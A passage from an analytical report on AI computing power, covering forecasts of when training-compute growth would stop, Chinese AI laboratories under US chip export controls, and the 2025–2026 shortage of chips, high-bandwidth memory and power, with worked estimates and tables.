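| Power, at one site | 1–5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power, across many sites | 2–45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Delay inside the machine | — | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

**Power.** Llama 3.1 needed about 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would be 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected more efficient chips to cut the power needed by a factor of four, shorter numbers by two and longer runs by three:

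27 megawatts × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 5.6 gigawatts

One forecast was that American data centres would have about 30 gigawatts of power for AI by 2030, and that the company with the most might use 8 gigawatts for a single training run. In this forecast, power was the limit that developers would probably hit first.

The bottlenecks in chip supply were high-bandwidth memory and the packaging that joins it to the processor. Manufacturers were expanding production of both by 30 to 100 percent a year. In the middle estimate, one developer could use 100 million H100-equivalents for training, enough for 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

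**Data.** Training takes about six operations per weight per token, and the usual rule is 20 tokens for each weight, so

compute = 6 × (tokens ÷ 20) × tokens = 0.3 × tokens²

The web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of about 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Pictures and video would allow larger runs, though nobody knows how much training on them would improve a model's reasoning. The data limit was the least certain of the estimates.

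**Delay.** A network updates its weights after each batch of examples, and every batch has to pass through the layers in order, forwards and then backwards. However many chips a developer buys,

shortest possible run = number of batches × number of layers × delay per layer

Epoch AI put the delay at about 110 microseconds per layer when eight GPUs work together, and 400 microseconds in a cluster of 300 million. Larger models have more layers and need more batches, so at some size a training run can no longer finish within nine months. This limit is a more precise version of Lohn and Musser's traffic problem, and Epoch AI estimated that it would not stop growth before 2030.

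Epoch AI left open whether anyone would pay for the chips and buildings, which would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. A year later, in *What will AI look like in 2030?* (2025), Epoch AI lowered the expected size to about 10²⁹ FLOP but was more confident that growth would continue. It argued that if developers' revenue kept growing at its recent rate, it would justify training clusters costing more than $100 billion. It also judged that public text would last until at least 2027 and that power was unlikely to hold back training before 2028. Google DeepMind, which benefits from optimism about AI investment, commissioned the 2025 report.

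By late 2026 the evidence was mixed. In 2025, Grok 4 had nearly three times the training compute that fourfold growth implied. But no larger run was known by the middle of 2026, when fourfold growth implied about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so larger runs may exist.

The hardware is closer to Epoch AI's target than the known training runs are. Colossus 2, the largest known AI data centre, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100s. With 8-bit numbers and 30 percent utilisation, it could in nine months perform

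1.5 million × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.3 × 23 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP

That is about 40 times Grok 4's training compute and a tenth of Epoch AI's original figure for 2030. The largest data centre would have to grow by a factor of only about 1.8 a year to close the gap in four years. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to have more than twice the capacity of Colossus 2 by January 2028.

Developers may prefer to use a very large data centre for experiments, as they already do with much of their compute. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model, yet testers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) describes using a large site to run many more experiments at once. The largest training run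 could therefore stop growing while the compute available for research kept rising.

Some of Epoch AI's later findings count against its own forecast. Training runs had been getting 1.4 times longer each year, which provided about a third of the growth in compute. Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical limit of about nine months around 2027, and its researchers have suggested that compute growth would then fall to between 2.5-fold and threefold a year. Four years of growth from Grok 4 at those rates would lead to a training run of only 2 to 4 × 10²⁸ FLOP in 2030. Epoch AI also points out that the leading laboratories have increased their compute partly by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. Once that share stops rising, their compute can grow only as fast as chip production. The computing power of chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in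 2023.

### How much to trust the next forecast of a halt

Carey, Thompson and colleagues, and Lohn and Musser all claimed that if compute kept growing at the same rate, it would become impossibly expensive by a certain date. These claims are close to arithmetic, and no later event has refuted them. Epoch AI also made a conditional forecast, of what would be feasible if somebody paid for it.

The forecasters went wrong in predicting what would follow the end of a particular trend. Showing that compute cannot keep growing 11.5-fold a year does not show whether it will stop growing or, for example, grow fivefold a year. Thompson and colleagues, like Lohn and Musser, expected researchers to turn to methods that needed less compute. Both groups underestimated how much companies would pay for more compute instead.

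This record is a weak reason to dismiss new warnings. It contains only a few forecasts, all made during one investment boom, and two of them were based on the same OpenAI trend. The optimists of 2018 also did worse than the pessimists. The five years of continued growth that Brockman forecast would have required a training run more than a thousand times the size of GPT-4's.

More importantly, the early warnings proved wrong because spending had room to grow, and that room has shrunk. In 2018 the most expensive AI experiment cost $10 million, and spending on one could rise 20,000-fold before it reached 1 percent of American GDP. According to Epoch AI, investment in AI infrastructure is now approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3 percent of America's roughly $30 trillion GDP. If it tripled every year, it would exceed GDP in just over three years, and long lead times could slow its growth sooner.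 A forecast that spending growth must fall sharply by about 2030 is therefore much better supported than the same forecast was in 2018 or 2022. A forecast that AI research will then stall needs further evidence about how much progress developers could make with compute that grows only as fast as chips improve.

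## Chinese AI laboratories under chip export controls, 2022–2026

Since 2022 the US government has limited which AI chips Chinese companies can buy. Researchers at these companies are capable and read the same papers as their American rivals, but they have much less compute. Because the two groups are working at the same time, comparing them is the closest thing to a present-day experiment on compute scarcity. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies have also rented American chips abroad, and smugglers have brought others into China.

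### Which chips Chinese companies could buy

In October 2022 the US barred sales to China of Nvidia's best AI chips, the A100 and H100. Nvidia then offered the A800 and H800, which had slower connections to other chips. The US barred those in October 2023. Nvidia's next substitute, the H20, was far slower at arithmetic. From April 2025 Nvidia needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, and according to Geopolitechs it sold none there in the quarter ending that July.

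The rules then loosened for a while. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports that in May 2026 Nvidia could not sell its newest generation, Blackwell, to Chinese customers but could sell the older H200 with a licence, reportedly up to 75,000 per customer. The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that the official in charge of export controls pressed staff to approve these sales faster. In November 2026 Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China, according to ABC News' *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (2026).

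Until that month Chinese companies could also rent as many chips as they liked in other countries, including Blackwells. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 largely closed this route. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 does about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so the limit is

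12,000,000 ÷ (2,000 × 8) = 750 H100s

That is tiny by current standards. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

### The hardware gap

Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, runs one of the country's biggest AI data centres at Horinger in Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its capacity from satellite photographs. They counted the cooling units on and around each building and used the amount of heat these could remove to estimate how much power the computers inside could use. They then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings, assuming four months between sale and use. They estimated that the data centre held about 105,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, together equivalent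 to 81,000 H100s.

The table compares Horinger with a somewhat larger Chinese site and with Colossus 2 in Tennessee, using figures from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* and *Colossus 2*.

| Data centre | H100-equivalents | Power for computers | Capital cost | H100-equivalents per megawatt | Cost per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Horinger | 81,000 | 170 MW | $6.4 billion | 480 | $79,000 |
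| VNET Bayin Ulanqab | 123,000 | 221 MW | $8.4 billion | 560 | $68,000 |
| Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion | 1,180 | $32,000 |

Horinger has about 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2. Cottier and Bye's 90 percent range for Horinger, 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, would put the share between 3 and 13 percent, and the higher estimate for Colossus 2, 1.5 million, would put it at about 5 percent. Huawei also needs about two and a half times as much power and money per unit of compute (last two columns), so China's plentiful electricity makes up for only part of its disadvantage.

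Building more sites won't help much without more chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 Nvidia H100s, and Nvidia to sell 5.9 million, equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei mainly lacks enough high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that sits beside an AI chip and feeds it data quickly. Half of its 2026 chips use slower memory instead, and about a third depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

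Even these figures may overstate Huawei's computing power, because they use peak speeds. A 910C has 0.76 times the peak speed of an H100, but DeepSeek's researchers put its performance at 0.6 times that of an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy, unstable and poorly documented, and found that leading Chinese developers still relied mainly on Nvidia.

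Huawei's output is therefore a poor guide to how much compute Chinese laboratories use. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated the country's total in two ways. One analyst added up chip shipments, domestic production, reported smuggling and rented foreign compute, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. A colleague, without seeing this result, estimated how much compute China's AI workloads must need and got about 2.8 million. The agreement offers limited reassurance, because the second analyst admitted to a lot of guesswork and said that both estimates could be wrong.

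Estimates of the American lead differ too. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, puts American compute at roughly seven times China's, while Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts it at nine times. According to an estimate quoted in Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry.

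### The capability gap

The gap between models is much smaller. Epoch AI found that from January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap was 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. People often treat this as the Chinese lag because the best open-weight models are Chinese, but the comparison leaves out any better models that Chinese companies keep closed and predates the American releases of autumn 2026.

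A comparison by country gives a longer lag. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023 (range 4 to 14). Every model that set a new record on the index in that time was American. Wang estimates the lag at six to nine months.

Other measures give different results. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put China about eight months behind in May 2026, though a commenter in *Chinese AI models are ~8 months behind and falling further behind* objected that only the government could run some of its tests. Caixin Global (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the gap at just 2.7 percent, but a small difference in score can take months to close. Estimates in months also depend on how the months are counted. Models rarely have identical scores, so an analyst has to match each Chinese model with an American one slightly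 above or below it, or fit a smooth curve to both groups, as scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

A lag of several months is surprisingly close to what a large compute gap should produce. Suppose that both countries have equally good algorithms and that capability depends only on effective compute, which Genewein and colleagues' estimates have growing about 11-fold a year at the frontier. A country with a ninth of the compute would then trail by

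log(9) ÷ log(11) ≈ 0.92 years, or 11 months

If effective compute grows 11-fold a year, a country with a quarter of the leader's compute would be expected to lag by seven months (11^(7 ÷ 12) ≈ 4), and one with nearly half by four months. Chinese laboratories have therefore done about twice as well as their country's share of compute would predict, or up to four times as well on the open-weight figure of four months. This is only a rough guide, because national totals are a poor measure of how much compute any one laboratory uses for training. The lag is short partly because frontier compute grows so fast. If growth in effective compute fell to 4.5-fold a year, the same ninefold gap would mean a lag of almost a year and a half.

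### Getting more out of each chip

Part of the difference comes from efficient methods. In testimony to a congressional committee, Kyle Chan described several that Chinese laboratories use, beginning with the mixture-of-experts design. In this design, each layer of a network contains many small sub-networks, and a selection step picks a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's V3 model of December 2024 has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for any one token. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the usual rule of six operations per weight per token the training compute was

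6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released five months before DeepSeek's V3, uses all 405 billion of its weights for every token and took more than 11 times as much compute to train. V3 did better on most of the benchmarks that DeepSeek published. DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million, but that figure excluded the experiments that led up to it.

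Mixture-of-experts reduces the arithmetic a model needs but not the memory, because the chips must still hold all 671 billion weights. This is a disadvantage for China, which is short of high-bandwidth memory. The other methods in Chan's testimony deal with attention, the step in which a transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. When a text doubles in length, the number of comparisons roughly quadruples.

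DeepSeek Sparse Attention uses a quick scoring step to choose the 2,048 most relevant earlier tokens, then does the full comparison only for those. At the end of a 128,000-token text, this reduces the number of full comparisons by a factor of about 62. The overall saving is smaller because the scoring step still looks at every earlier token, but DeepSeek cut its prices by more than half when it introduced the method in 2025. Z.ai has since adopted it.

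Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, went further with a design called Kimi Linear, in which three of every four attention layers keep a fixed-size summary instead of a growing record of the whole text. Moonshot reported that this cut the record's memory use by up to 75 percent and made the model write up to six times faster when the text was a million tokens long.

These inventions might have appeared without the export controls, although *Rethinking LLM Advancement* might lead readers to credit the controls. Google researchers had shown the value of mixture-of-experts in 2017, and every company that serves millions of users wants cheaper inference. Nobody knows what DeepSeek would have built with 100,000 H100s. The laboratories also published their methods, so American companies can use them on far more hardware.

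Chinese laboratories still describe computing power as a constraint, despite their gains in efficiency. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that "everyone is actually having less compute, advanced compute, to work with", and expected delays in training Tencent's next models. Alibaba warned that the rule could affect its data centre plans abroad. Moonshot had already paused new subscriptions because it was running out of servers, according to Creative Strategies' *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips*. A Huawei executive has claimed that China has largely overcome the restrictions, but Huawei has a commercial interest in that claim because it sells the replacement chips.

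### Rented chips, smuggled chips and American answers

Before November 2026, some leading Chinese laboratories still had access to the best hardware. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concluded that Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, which they used over the internet. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October 2026 that rented chips abroad could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027.

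Smuggling may be just as important. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At Colossus 2's ratio of compute to power, that would be

1,500 megawatts × 1,180 ≈ 1.8 million H100-equivalents

The true figure is probably lower, since older chips do less computing per megawatt. But even half that figure would be a third of ChinaTalk's total for the whole country and more than ten times the capacity of Horinger. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) reports that American officials also suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power in Southeast Asia, of diverting chips to China.

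ChinaTalk's total and probably the ninefold gap already account for some rented and smuggled chips, so these chips alone don't explain why Chinese models do better than the simple calculation predicts. But because of these chips, Horinger's 7 percent is not a valid measure of the computing power Chinese researchers had.

In distillation, a developer sends a large number of questions to a rival's model and trains its own model on the answers, which gives it some of the benefit of the rival's experiments without having to run them. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggled chips, rented chips and the outputs of American models as the three things that kept Chinese companies close to the frontier. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that both the American government and American laboratories are now clamping down. No one has published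 a good estimate of how many months distillation saves.

A follower can also learn which research directions work without copying a leading model's answers. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, it hid most of the model's reasoning, but the release showed that training a model to reason at length worked. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later. It still had to find a training method, but it didn't have to spend compute on all the other directions that might have failed. Because experiments take up most of a leading laboratory's research compute, knowing which ones to skip could help more than any of the efficient designs. Denain and Wu's spending figures weakly support this idea, since MiniMax and Z.ai spent a smaller share of their research compute budgets on experiments and other preparatory work than OpenAI did.

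### Following the frontier and advancing it

Chinese laboratories have stayed within a year of their rivals despite having perhaps a ninth as much compute. This is good evidence that falling behind in hardware does not quickly halt research. It is much weaker evidence about a shortage affecting everyone, because there would be no better-equipped laboratory to first test the ideas that need the most compute, and no stronger model to learn from.

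The laboratories' compute also grew, though they had less than they wanted. Horinger alone went from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 81,000 in August 2026. A stall would require the supply to stop growing, or nearly stop, and no Chinese company has experienced that yet.

Compute is also not the only difference between the two countries. Wang points out that American companies earn far more and attract many of China's researchers, partly with higher salaries and partly with better access to compute. Some of the seven-month lag may therefore be due to money and people. China has not set a record on the index since 2023, which is what one would expect if finding new methods takes more compute than reproducing them, but these other differences make it harder to argue that hardware was the cause.

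The November 2026 rule should make the export controls a clearer test of how limited compute affects AI research. AIAIAI.FYI reports that SemiAnalysis expects Chinese laboratories to move training back to China and use foreign data centres for inference. By the simple calculation above, losing a third of the country's compute would lengthen the lag only from 11 months to about 13. Companies that trained mainly on rented chips would lose much more than a third of their compute, and those that relied on distillation would lose that help at the same time. If the lag grows sharply in 2027, it will be hard to tell whether the loss of compute or the loss of distillation was responsible.

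## The shortage of chips, memory and power in 2025 and 2026

Export controls made computing power scarce for Chinese laboratories, but by early 2026 American developers with tens of billions of dollars to spend could not get as much as they wanted either. Their suppliers were short of electricity, advanced chips and memory. A working data centre needs all three, so

new capacity = smallest of (processors, memory ÷ memory per chip, power ÷ power per chip)

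Suppose suppliers can provide ten million processors in a year, enough memory for eight million of them and enough power for nine million. Developers can run only eight million. If memory output rises by half, they can run only one million more, because power becomes the limit. This is why people in the industry blamed one component after another and often disagreed about which was the bottleneck.

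### Power

Electricity was a prominent worry in 2025. That July, Anthropic projected that the American AI industry would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, roughly the output of 50 large nuclear reactors, according to Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. OpenAI's data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025.

A one-gigawatt data centre needs as much power at one site as about 800,000 American homes use on average. Before a utility connects it, engineers must check that the local lines and substations can carry the load on the hottest day of the year or when a power station fails. If the equipment can't, the utility must get permits for new lines and buy large transformers, which manufacturers build to order. Other data centres and new power stations are waiting for the same kind of study, and when one project drops out,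 the engineers may have to redo the calculations for those behind it in the queue.

A developer can avoid much of this wait by burning gas on site, but then it needs turbines. Lennart Heim, a researcher who co-founded Epoch AI, told Scientific American that the turbine industry had been flat for a decade before AI companies placed huge orders. In October 2026, *The memory shortage will last until 2030, SK Hynix says* (Ganglani, 2026) reported that investors feared delays in building data centres would slow AI spending.

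### Advanced chips and packaging

The Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. In January 2026 it said it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and customers still asked for more. In June its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told reporters, "We are trying not to become the bottleneck" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply*).

Part of the difficulty was advanced packaging. An AI processor and its memory are separate pieces of silicon with thousands of connections between them, far too many for an ordinary circuit board, so the manufacturer mounts them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer with very fine wiring. TSMC calls its main version of this process CoWoS. A mistake at this late stage can ruin both a finished processor and several expensive memory stacks.

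Packaging capacity can grow fairly quickly. Chen (2026) reports in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* that the equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and that the rumoured target is 200,000 wafers (the silicon discs on which chips are made) a month. But in September 2026 both packaging and TSMC's most advanced chip production were still in short supply, and Nvidia and Apple were taking most of it, according to Chen's *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (2026). Martin (2026) reports in *What Nvidia’s Massive Supply-Demand Gap Says About AI Mania* that Nvidia indicated supply could fall about $100 billion short of demand in 2027. That gap is slightly more than Nvidia's revenue for a quarter.

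A new chip factory takes years to build and bring into production. The chipmaker first builds a clean room, a hall with filtered air and very little vibration, because a speck of dust can ruin a circuit. It then installs machines that only a few suppliers make and adjusts hundreds of production steps until enough of the chips work. Heim pointed out that only a handful of firms can build these factories and that all of them are fully booked.

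Chip-makers also delay building factories because a half-empty one loses a great deal of money, so they prefer to wait for firm orders. Heim said that TSMC would go bankrupt if it built a factory without a customer and then used less than 80 percent of it, though that is surely an exaggeration for a company of its size.

### High-bandwidth memory

By the end of 2025, memory was also in short supply. The American memory company Micron said in its *Fiscal Q1 2026 Earnings Call Prepared Remarks* (2025) that it had already sold all the high-bandwidth memory it would make in 2026 and could not meet demand in any of its markets. The following July, the columnist Chuang (2026) argued in *Column* that memory had replaced compute as the bottleneck.

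High-bandwidth memory is made from DRAM, the ordinary working memory of phones and computers. Mark Lapedus explains in *High-Bandwidth Memory (HBM) Is Sold Out. So What’s Next?* that the manufacturer stacks four, six or eight DRAM chips and joins them with tiny vertical wires that run through the silicon. Newer stacks have twelve. Because the connections are short and numerous, the processor can fetch data much faster than from chips elsewhere on a circuit board.

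A gigabyte of this memory uses about three times as much wafer as a gigabyte of DDR5, the current standard type of DRAM. The chips are larger for the same storage, because they need room for the vertical wires and for the circuits that drive so many connections. Stacking also wastes good chips, since one bad layer can spoil the whole stack. If each layer has a 97 percent chance of surviving,

0.97⁸ ≈ 78% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 0.97¹² ≈ 69% of twelve-layer stacks

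Micron expects the three-to-one ratio to rise with each new generation.

Because both kinds of memory come from the same factories, AI demand raises the price of ordinary memory too. Suppose a factory moves 30 percent of its wafers to high-bandwidth memory:

total output = 70% + (30% ÷ 3) = 80% of the original

Phone and computer makers lose 30 percent of their supply, and AI companies gain only a third of what those makers lose. CSIS's *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch* cites estimates that data centres will use 50 to 70 percent of the memory chips made in 2026. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron control about 95 percent of the world's supply.

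All three are building factories. The dates below come from Micron and PC Gamer.

| Factory | Expected opening |
|---|---|
| Micron, Idaho (first) | mid-2027 |
| Micron, Idaho (second) | end of 2028 |
| Samsung, Pyeongtaek | 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Cheongju | late 2028 |
| SK Hynix, Indiana | late 2028 |
| Micron, New York | 2030 |

Until then, most of the growth has to come from fitting more memory onto each wafer in existing factories. Micron expected the industry to ship only about 20 percent more DRAM in 2026 than in 2025, measured by storage capacity.

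### Epoch AI's estimate of supply and demand

In May 2026 Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how many tokens the newest Nvidia chips could produce if they did nothing but answer requests. It counted the 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips sold by the end of 2025, about 40 percent of the world's AI compute, and assumed that all of them ran Kimi K2.6, a large Chinese open-weight model. These chips sit in racks of 72. For a request with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, the calculation for a GB200 rack goes like this:

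1. The rack reads the whole input at once and stores intermediate results for later use. This takes a lot of arithmetic, about 1 millisecond per user.
2. It then writes the answer one token at a time. For every token, the chips must fetch the model's weights, 500 gigabytes of them, from memory again. Over 1,000 tokens this takes 868 milliseconds, however many users share the rack. Each user adds about 0.5 milliseconds for fetching stored results and another 0.5 for arithmetic.
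3. The chips can do arithmetic for one group of users while they fetch data for another, so the time for a group is whichever total is longer:

time = larger of (1.5 × users) and (869 + 0.5 × users) milliseconds

4. The two totals are equal at about 870 users. The rack then writes 870,000 tokens in 1.3 seconds, or roughly 670,000 a second, and adding more users gains nothing.

Real racks are slower. Epoch AI compared a more detailed version of this model with 111 test runs and found that chips reached about 65 percent of their peak speed at arithmetic and 30 percent of their peak speed at fetching data. That lowered the figure to 400,000 tokens a second for each GB200 rack. There were 27,000 of these racks, which gives

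27,000 × 400,000 ≈ 11 billion tokens per second

and the faster GB300 racks bring the total to about 20 billion. Longer inputs reduce it drastically:

| Input tokens per request | World output, tokens per second |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

A typical request from a coding agent has about 25,000 tokens of input, and long sessions can reach several hundred thousand. As customers move from chat to agents, the same chips therefore produce far fewer tokens.

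Epoch AI expected supply to grow about 3.4-fold a year. Demand seemed to be growing about tenfold a year, judging by the number of tokens Google processed and an estimate for all providers. The initial level of demand is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI calculated that if every software engineer who used AI daily used it as heavily as engineers at Meta and Apple did, their demand would be between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens a second.

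These ranges are too wide to date a shortage. If the growth rates hold,

years until demand exceeds supply = log(supply ÷ demand) ÷ log(10 ÷ 3.4)

With short requests, demand overtakes supply in more than four years under the low demand figure and in a year and a half under the high one. If all the requests are long, demand overtakes supply in ten months under the low figure, and under the high figure it was already eight times what the chips could serve.

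The demand figures are also weak. The high one is based on reports that some Apple engineers are allowed to spend up to $300 a day on tokens, not on what they actually spend. The growth figures count tokens from large and small models together, though a token in one of Google's search summaries probably takes far less computing than one from Kimi K2.6. If small models account for most of the growth, the need for compute is growing much more slowly than tenfold. Epoch AI acknowledges most of this. The supply estimate leaves out 60 percent of the world's AI compute, which makes it too low, but assumes that none of the remaining chips are used for research, which makes it too high.

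### Usage limits and prices

Companies' actions are better evidence of a shortage. In late March 2026 heavy users of Anthropic's Claude complained of reaching their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers they would use up their allowance faster at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing Sora, its video generator, while the number of developers using its coding assistant each week rose to four million. The timing suggests that OpenAI wanted the chips for coding, though financial losses could also explain the closure.

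Flat-rate subscriptions made rationing more likely. A subscriber who uses an AI model ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve, but pays the same fee. Heim thought AI companies preferred limiting usage to raising prices, at least for the time being, because everyone could then keep using the product.

Companies that rent out chips had no such hesitation. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the price of an hour on a GPU rose about 30 percent in early 2026. By November the market rent for Nvidia's H200, a chip that first shipped in 2024, was $6.53 an hour, according to Parekh. Renting a thousand of them for 30 days would cost

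1,000 × 720 hours × $6.53 ≈ $4.7 million

A thousand H800s would have cost $1.1 million to $2.2 million for the same time at the rents Denain and Wu assumed. The H800 has the same peak arithmetic speed as the H200, but the H200 has more and faster memory, so the comparison is not exact. Still, a researcher renting chips in late 2026 probably got less computing per dollar than a year or two before, the reverse of the usual trend.

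Memory prices rose even faster. Micron's average DRAM price went up about 20 percent in one quarter at the end of 2025. The company kept 57 percent of its revenue after production costs that quarter, and it forecast that this share would reach 81 percent two quarters later (S&P Global, 2026). Dell expected to raise the price of its personal computers by 15 to 20 percent.

Some chip rents fell in November 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI and rents out many of its chips, cut its price for small groups of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour to between $10 and $12. Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. Contract rents for Nvidia's B300 and GB300 fell 10 percent that month, the first monthly fall on record for most types of contract, according to SemiAnalysis figures reported in *英伟达顶尖GPU价格首次“环比下跌”，需求崩了吗？* by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). The Information's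 *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply", and its *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports that some start-ups were quietly trying to pass on capacity they had rented.

SemiAnalysis did not think demand had weakened. For most of 2026, large customers had tied up almost all new chips in contracts of up to five years, so the few short-term deals were at distorted prices. New supply was now arriving, including about 300 megawatts that foreign customers had to give up under the American export rule of November. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, said rents were falling only for groups of fewer than 5,000 chips without fast connections, and were still rising steeply for large clusters. Musk has an interest in high rents because he has large clusters to rent out, but SpaceX was also looking to rent chips from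 others so that it could keep the unleased part of Colossus 2 for training.

### Spending and its financing

According to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) adds up the future spending commitments of these four companies and Oracle. The total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it is a poor measure of how fast they will build.

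The same article reports that Alphabet and Meta now have negative free cash flow, which means they spend more on buildings and equipment than their businesses bring in. Both companies are very profitable and can cover the difference from savings or by borrowing. But spending by the largest cloud companies has been growing by about 70 percent a year, and a company with negative cash flow can sustain that rate only if its income grows very fast or lenders remain willing to fund it.

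Memory companies have enough cash to expand. SK Hynix made an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won ($62 billion) on revenue of 104.6 trillion won in the third quarter of 2026. It plans to spend at least 40 trillion won on new capacity this year and to return 100 trillion won to shareholders, though much of that money comes from a one-off investment gain. Construction times limit its expansion more than cash does, and so does the fear of building too much, because memory prices have collapsed after earlier booms.

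### When suppliers expect relief

Memory makers expect 2027 to be worse than 2026. In July, Samsung predicted that the shortage would last through 2028 (Chen 2026, *Samsung*). The head of SK Hynix predicted that 2027 would be the worst year and expected the shortage to continue until at least 2030 (Roach 2026, *SK Hynix says 2027 will be the 'worst year' for memory shortage*). In late October, both companies still expected it to last for years, partly because newer kinds of memory are harder to make (Wang 2026, *Samsung, SK Hynix say memory crunch could drag on for years*).

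These companies benefit if customers believe them, because a buyer who expects a long shortage is more willing to sign a binding contract lasting several years. Samsung was moving 60 to 70 percent of its capacity into such contracts. Many investors were less convinced. Wang's *Memory shortage could turn into a glut by 2028 as chipmakers expand* (2026) describes their doubts in July, and by late October SK Hynix's shares had fallen by more than half since the middle of the year. Still, SK Hynix had already signed agreements covering more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output, so its customers evidently took the risk of a shortage seriously.

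Rents for AI chips could keep falling while memory stays scarce. Rents depend mainly on chips that are already running or soon will be, while today's memory contracts affect how many chips Nvidia and others can finish in 2027 and 2028. Parekh cites a JPMorgan estimate from June that shipments of AI chips would rise from 10.1 million in 2025 to 16.3 million in 2026 and 23.3 million in 2027, increases of about 61% and 43%.

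### Why research did not stall

The best AI models kept improving throughout the shortage. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, GPT-5.5 was well ahead of GPT-5 by April 2026, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set another record in November.

One reason is that the leading laboratories use only part of the world's AI compute, so their compute could grow faster than the total supply. The table gives Epoch AI's rough estimates for the end of 2025.

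| Developer | H100-equivalents in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million |
| Anthropic | 1 million or more |
| xAI | 600,000 to 700,000 |
| Google DeepMind | slightly under half of Google's 4 million |
| Meta's AI laboratory | perhaps half of Meta's 2.3 million |
| Whole world | 12 to 16 million |

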